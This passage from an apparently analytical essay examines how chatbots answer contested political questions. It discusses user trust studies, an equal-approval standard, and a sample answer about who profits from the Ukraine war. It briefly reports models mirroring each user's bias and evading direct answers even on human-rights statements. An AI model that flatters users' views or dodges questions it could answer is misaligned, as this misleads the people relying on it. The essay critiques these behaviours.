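Three other techniques apply to a model's behaviour as a whole. The model can treat all users alike, mirror each user's bias, or come with a published account of its leanings, which the researchers compare to a nutrition label. A fourth technique relies on a market of models with different biases, from which users can choose. Mirroring works badly for factual questions, because people with opposing biases who asked who started a war would get different answers. Letting users choose a model has a similar weakness, since they may pick one that agrees with them.

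The researchers also tested models on 48 statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, for which they thought a direct answer was appropriate. GPT-4o gave one in 64.6 per cent of cases. Claude 3.5 Sonnet set out several views in 68.8 per cent and avoided the question in another 16.7 per cent. GPT-4o labelled the answers, including its own, and a human check of small samples agreed with the labels only 75 per cent of the time. The models are also old. Still, the gap between them is large, and it suggests that a model can give balanced answers even to questions where hardly anyone would defend the other side.

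Stray proposes a more measurable standard, maximum equal approval. People on each side say whether an answer fairly includes their view, and the best answer is the one with the highest approval that is equal on both sides. If one answer gets 80 per cent approval from one side and 30 from the other, a second gets 70 from each, and a third gets 40 from each, the second wins. It has more approval than the third on both sides, and its approval is equal, unlike the first's. When Stray and colleagues applied the rule to American policy disputes, GPT's balanced answer won on 12 of 20 issues.

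The standard suits disputes about values. Stray bases it on equal respect for the people who disagree, not on a claim that their views are equally good, and compares it to a mediator trying to favour every party equally. But someone who asks a chatbot what happened in a war may not be a party to the dispute, and may want information rather than mediation.

Both sides might find their views fairly represented in an answer that misinforms them, as Stray's own example shows. He asked a very small Llama model whether the war in Gaza was a genocide and got one answer that leaned towards no, one that leaned towards yes, and one that set out both cases. He suggests that the third is probably the right default, though only a survey could confirm it. But that answer ends by claiming that "genocide" is not a standard term in international law, although the Genocide Convention defines it.

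### How readers take hedged answers

People seem to trust balanced chatbots more than ones that contradict them. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), average trust was 5.49 for a balanced chatbot, 5.17 for one that reinforced the user's view and 4.56 for one that opposed it. Roughly 30 people used each version, so the gap between the balanced and reinforcing chatbots could easily be chance, but people clearly trusted the opposing one less.

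The much larger survey by Stray and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Participants gave very low ratings to 4 per cent of the balanced answers, 7 per cent of the models' default answers and 14 per cent of the one-sided answers. Those who liked the balanced answers praised their respectful tone and impartiality, but praised their clarity and concision less often than those who liked the default answers did.

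How a chatbot expresses its confidence has only a small effect on trust. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) compared several ways of marking how reliable an answer was. Verbal confidence labels earned the most trust and percentages the least, but the gap was only 0.13 standard deviations, and these differences largely vanished once participants learned whether the answer was right. Before learning this, they trusted correct answers only 0.08 standard deviations more than wrong ones. Developers therefore have little reason to fear that stating confidence will drive users away, but they also can't assume that users will rely on an answer only as much as it deserves.

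*Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025) studied a chatbot that helped people compare political parties. Most users found it balanced, while 9.9 per cent thought it somewhat favoured certain parties and 1.6 per cent thought it strongly favoured them. Interviewees generally knew that chatbots make mistakes, but they accepted its recommendations at face value until the researchers reminded them of this. A neutral tone may make the problem worse, since people who detect no bias have less reason to check for errors.

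What people learn is harder to establish. In *Search or Chat?* (2026), people who explored a debated topic with a chatbot felt they had learned about as much as those who used a search engine (average ratings of 3.85 and 3.88). Most of the chatbot users (66.3 per cent) didn't change their attitude, but people can understand an issue better without changing sides. Feeling informed is weak evidence of being informed, because in the persuasion experiments, inaccurate claims were linked to the feeling of having learned a lot as strongly as accurate ones were.

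None of these studies compared an answer that only lists views with one that also weighs them. A good experiment would give each participant one of these answers to a question about a war, then test whether they could say which explanation had the most support, how sure they should be, and what would change the assessment. It should also measure trust, in case people trust the more informative answer less.

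### The Ukraine answer, rewritten

An answer that avoids being called evasive might look like this. Its last paragraph is for a user who also asks whether Ukraine should keep fighting.

> Among the parties for which estimates exist, Norway has probably gained the most money from the war. Estimates of its extra gas income range from $30 billion for 2022 alone to $110 billion for 2022 and 2023 together. India gained much less, saving perhaps $4 billion to $10 billion a year on Russian oil while discounts were large. Arms makers and American gas exporters also earned more, but I can't rank them because I know of no good estimate of what they would have earned without the war. These gains don't show that any of them caused the war. Vladimir Putin ordered the invasion, and Norway would have profited from a gas shortage whoever was behind it. I think it very unlikely that Norway or India wanted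 the war. India's oil purchases do help fund Russia, but that doesn't mean India wants the fighting to continue. Whether Ukraine should fight on depends partly on your priorities. The case for fighting is stronger if you care most about keeping people out of Russian occupation and expect Russia to break a ceasefire, and weaker if you care most about preventing deaths in the next year or two and expect a ceasefire to hold. I can estimate whether a ceasefire would hold, but I can't use evidence to determine which of these aims should matter most to you.

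Even the lowest estimate for Norway is about three times the highest for India, so Norway ranks above India whichever estimate is right. The answer can therefore state the order fairly confidently while giving a wide range for the amounts.

The wording "very unlikely" makes clear that the answer's rejection of blame is firmer than its ranking. The rejection goes only as far as the evidence supports. The answer doesn't claim that nobody profits from prolonging the war, which would be as unsupported as the accusation. On fighting, it links each conclusion to a priority and a forecast, so users who disagree can see whether the disagreement is about values or about what Russia would do.

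This form has drawbacks. The first two paragraphs are more than twice as long as the original answer, and some users will stop reading before the part about blame. The figures can also go out of date, as they would have when India's discounts disappeared. This is less of a problem for a vague list, mainly because it contains less information.

The rewritten answer can also be wrong. If the model has misjudged Norway's gains, every user who asks will get the same mistaken ranking, and a confident tone could make the error harder to correct. Some people will see the sentence about Putin as taking sides. If they rate the answer poorly, and the developer trains on those ratings without separately rewarding accuracy, later versions may go back to writing "some argue".

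Even the conditional paragraph could influence readers through what it includes and omits. It mentions occupation and deaths but not, for instance, whether a Russian victory would encourage other invasions. Adding every relevant value would bring back the long list, so the model has to choose a few and should offer to consider others.

Length is the easiest drawback to reduce. The chatbot could ask which question the user means, though that takes an extra exchange and many users would rather have an answer straight away. It could also answer in one sentence and give details if asked: "Norway has probably gained the most money, but that isn't evidence that it wanted the war."
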